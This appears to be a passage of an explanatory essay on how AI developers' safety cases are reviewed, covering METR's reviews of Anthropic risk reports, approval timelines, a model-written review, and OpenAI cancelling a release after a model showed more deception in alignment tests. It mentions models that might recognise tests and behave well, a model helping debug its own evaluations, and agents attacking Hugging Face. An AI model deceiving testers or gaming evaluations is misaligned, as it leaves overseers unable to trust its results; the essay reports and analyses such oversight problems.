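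A better survey would not have filled the argument's other gaps. Progress could accelerate enormously without any model fully automating a researcher's job, for example if AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research. METR also wanted Anthropic to explain why AI research would be automated earlier than other dangerous fields, because the report treated its automation as an early warning for those fields.

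METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on the original report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating an important field of research.

That second kind of evidence came from releasing the model, so Anthropic could not have had it when it approved the release. METR (2026) relied on similar evidence in its review of the Sabotage Risk Report, saying it would have been less confident without several weeks of public deployment free of major incidents. Bowkis and colleagues warn against relying on correction after release when a model could be dangerous.

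### What Anthropic changed

During the review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it had contacted never directly said the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had counted this person among the 16 who did not believe the model met it. The survey had also asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, but the Risk Report left out that word, which made the result sound slightly stronger. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and removed them from an updated version of its review, but kept its larger objections.

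According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic left its rating for automated research unchanged in the August 2026 Risk Report but was noticeably less confident in it. ai.rud.is gives the unchanged rating as "low", although February's was "very low". By then Anthropic was also estimating how much AI had accelerated its research, which is closer to what METR had asked for. The Next Web reports that Anthropic found its research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

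thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought Anthropic had been right to release the model but that its process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. METR's review supports the same distinction, since a correct decision can rest on evidence too weak to justify it.

METR's independence also had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though the review appeared without redactions. After an earlier pilot, METR's reviewers said they had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith, and that their methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

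### Outside review and the next model

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's reports, including the pilot sabotage risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic (2025) finished the review draft of the pilot on 20 August 2025, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated 28 October.

| What METR reviewed | Starting date | Review finished | Days |
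|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
| Section on automated research | 6 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 | 52 |

Anthropic's next major model arrived before METR had finished reviewing the case for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, about 60 days after the release of Opus 4.6. METR published its review on 8 May and noted that the review did not apply to Mythos Preview. By the time the public learned that the case for Opus 4.6 was inadequate, that model had been out for three months and Anthropic already had a more capable one.

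METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers the four weeks to 16 March and came out in May, when its evidence was at least six weeks old.

If Anthropic had started a 52-day review only when each model was ready, and waited for it to finish before releasing the model, the 60-day interval would have become 112 days. It could shorten the wait by giving reviewers early versions. Reviewers could also concentrate on company practices, such as monitoring and survey design, which change more slowly than models. METR's criticisms of the survey would be just as useful for the next model if Anthropic still used surveys.

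OpenAI has left even less time between releases. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol, a successor to its smaller model, on 29 September. METR's fastest review of an Anthropic report took longer than the 26 days between them.

### Approving 186 pages

The August Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). At 400 words a page, an approver could read it in a little over five hours. The approver could therefore read the whole report, but the assurance it gives depends on how much of its contents they can verify.

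Careful reading is enough to find some errors in a safety report. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally described the alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June (Anthropic, 2026). The error made the model sound riskier than the company believed, so it was unlikely to cause harm, but it concerned one of the document's most important judgements, and anyone who compared the two passages could have found it. This single example doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors, but a company could measure that by planting false statements in drafts.

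An approver can also check the evidence behind a few important claims. Reading 16 survey responses would take perhaps an hour, and would have shown that the most reassuring answer allowed for a 49% chance. Comparing the threshold definitions with those in the previous report would take even less time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. An approver who saw only that the models were below the new threshold would not know that they might have crossed the old one.

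The approver has to take other claims on trust, including that the tests ran as described, that the logs are complete, and that the authors thought of every place where something could go wrong. The February report did not account for the contractor platforms where Anthropic's biological filters were switched off, and rereading it would not have revealed the omission.

The approver may also have to trust the model under assessment. Anthropic says its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test it, analyse the results and fix problems. It warns that teams in this position may accept code they don't fully understand. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no dangerous goals in the model. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence about the model's goals came from tests that the model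 may have helped debug.

The August report came out on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July. A month is quick for a report this long, but the situation can change in that time. Anthropic did account for some later events, raising its rating for misalignment after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that senior staff disagreed about whether to raise it.

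The report also discusses Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to thezvi. Staff were already using Model 2, the company's most capable model, for research, although it had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public release.

### A review that took 24 minutes

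Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report for misrepresentations, omissions and unnecessary redactions. The model could search internal messages, documents and code. It finished in 24 minutes, enough time for a person to read about 14 of the 186 pages.

Mythos 5 first disclosed its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the section it reviewed largely faithful, but found one part more reassuring than the record supported. It also wrote that a method for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic should have published an abstract description of one incident instead of redacting it completely.

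This review was useful because no outside reader could have known what the redacted incident was. But it had the same weakness as METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to check itself, and nobody knows how many problems it missed. An approver could treat Mythos 5's findings as leads for a person to check, as CAISI's staff did with the flags from their AI reviewers.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. It published the report anyway, with the criticisms included. Including them left readers better informed, but the review did not delay anything. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review but had not.

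### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Safety tests can still stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had performed poorly on alignment tests and shown higher levels of deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

This evidence was much easier for an approver to use than Anthropic's survey. The testers had seen the model misbehave, so nobody had to infer anything from a lack of failures. They could also compare the model with earlier ones. Suppose a previous model deceived its testers in 20 of 1,000 runs and the new one did so in 40. If both models were equally deceptive, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. An executive can see that the new model is more deceptive without understanding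 how it works, and can ask to read a few of the 40 transcripts.

Refusing may also have been easier than usual. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Sol ready to release the next day, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face had made another incident more damaging. A company with only one new model and a competitor about to launch would find refusing harder, even with the same test results.

The cancellation shows that OpenAI will act on clear evidence of misbehaviour. It is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a model that recognised the tests and behaved well in them, because the approvers would then receive a favourable report. They would also lack clear evidence if the tests could no longer measure an ability, as happened with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

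### The author of OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI within days of that decision. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches during his three and a half years at the company. He had also led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI judges whether a model is too risky to release. thezvi describes him as the lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra system card.

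Robinson explained his decision in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. He attributes this to a culture that assumes people can solve problems as they arise. He argues that releasing systems first and strengthening the safeguards later makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable.

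He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slower planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience in aircraft or reactor safety. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he does not think new rules alone would be enough.

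Robinson's account carries weight because he knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI produced its safety reports. But it is one person's account, and he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said that speaking out was his own decision. His criticism of the company's culture is also harder to check than a claim that a particular report was wrong.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He said OpenAI was also strengthening the security of its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim about holding models back, but it doesn't resolve Robinson's complaint about pace, since OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day.

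Joshua Achiam, who also works at OpenAI, agreed with the core of Robinson's criticism. He wrote that AI companies had not adopted enough of other industries' professional safety practices, and that methods that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

More time and better engineering would help with many of the faults in these reports, such as survey wording or an unchecked test environment, but Robinson does not think they would be enough to make models behave as intended. On The Ezra Klein Show, he called alignment a science problem that "we don't know how" to solve.
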